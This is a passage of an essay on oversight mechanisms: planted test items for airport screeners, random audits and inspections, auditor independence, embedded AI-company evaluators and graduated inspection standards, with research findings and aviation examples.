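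Reports are useful only if somebody acts on them. In November 2018, between the two MAX crashes, a pilot used NASA's reporting system to call the aircraft's flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient", but the MAX kept flying for four more months.

### Planted failures

Airport screeners look at thousands of X-ray images for each real bomb or gun, so they could easily stop expecting to find one. Many airports therefore use software that occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag. When the screener presses a button to report the weapon, the software shows whether it was fake.

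Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In a 2007 follow-up, short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again.

But people who expect more targets also raise more false alarms, so planted X-ray images may mean longer queues and more searches of innocent passengers' bags. Little evidence from real checkpoints has been published, partly because governments keep the results secret. Planting images does not guarantee good security. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock weapons or explosives past American screeners in 67 of 70 tests. These tests covered the whole checkpoint, including body searches, which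 planted images do not improve.

Coding agents could use the same method by occasionally proposing a harmless decoy command and showing the user afterwards whether they had approved it. Some users would surely find this irritating.

Training can also expose operators to failures before they start the job. In Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's life-support experiment, the researchers warned all 24 participants that the diagnostic aid could be wrong. One group also experienced some wrong diagnoses during training, and later checked significantly more of the readings they needed to verify the aid's advice. But they still didn't check everything, and the training didn't eliminate the risk of following bad advice. Seeing a failure seems to affect people more than a warning does, which fits the finding that a program with varying reliability kept people more alert. The experiment was small and short, so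 we don't know how soon the effect wears off.

### Checks on a schedule

An audit or inspection that happens regardless of complaints can find harm that victims don't know about. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) told randomly chosen villages in Indonesia that government auditors would definitely examine their road project, while other villages faced the usual chance of about 4%. Independent engineers estimated what each road should have cost. The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. Olken also encouraged villagers to attend meetings and hold officials to account, much as fire-alarm oversight would, but this made little difference on average.

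Random inspections can also prevent injuries. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that were not inspected. Injury claims fell by 9.4% and their cost by 26%. The study found no sign that the inspected firms lost jobs or sales.

Who pays the auditor matters a great deal. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors reported 7% of factories as breaking the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors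 were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

This result raises doubts about the White House accord, under which each AI company hires its own auditor. AI auditors may be more honest than obscure pollution consultants because they get more public attention and some are nonprofits with a reputation to protect. But the companies could avoid much of the problem by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors.

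More inspections don't always improve compliance much. In a second experiment in Gujarat, published in 2018 as *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo and colleagues doubled the rate of inspections for some factories and required the regulator to choose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. Officials were better at finding the worst polluters when they used their own judgement. A sensible inspector would probably use both methods, making most visits where trouble seems likely and a few at random to find problems the targeted visits miss.

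### Evaluators inside AI companies

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. The next month, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

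An evaluator already working inside a company can ask about a strange log entry the day it appears, without waiting for a complaint. Outsiders often didn't learn what had happened in the incidents of summer 2026 until months later. But these arrangements are too new for anyone to know how well they work, and the companies that agree to them may be the ones with the least to hide.

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives trades. The New York Times reported that about 110 examiners from two agencies worked inside the bank, but none worked in the office that made the trades. Six evaluators at an AI company can also miss a great deal, and they may grow reluctant to embarrass the staff they share an office with. Rotating evaluators would reduce that risk, but it would also remove people who have learned how the company works.

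The evaluators also have no power to stop anything. METR can only write a report, whereas bank examiners can refer problems to an agency that can order a bank to change. Companies also take a risk, since every person with access to a model or an unpublished plan could leak it.

### Relaxing checks without dropping them

All of these arrangements take time and money, and a good record can be a sound reason to use them less. An inspector who visits a safe factory as often as a dangerous one wastes visits. But it is hard to relax checks so that they tighten again automatically when conditions change.

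Factories solved a simple version of this problem decades ago. Under MIL-STD-105, a standard for American military purchases, an inspector tested a sample from each batch of goods. After ten acceptable batches in a row, the inspector could switch to smaller samples if production was steady. A single rejected batch brought back the normal sample size, and two rejections within five batches under normal inspection brought in a stricter test. The buyer and the supplier knew these rules in advance, so inspectors could tighten the checks without waiting for a scandal or winning an argument.

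The method works because testing never stops completely, so a decline in quality eventually shows up. It works less well for rare disasters, which ten good batches can't rule out. If a fault could kill hundreds of people, the first bad result would come too late. For such systems, it is safer to relax the checks on minor faults first and keep testing under conditions that would reveal the serious ones.

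The FAA has tried something similar with Boeing. After the crashes, its own inspectors took over issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025, the agency let Boeing issue the certificates again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. If the FAA finds more defects in its weeks than Boeing reports in its own, it will have a good reason to take the job back.
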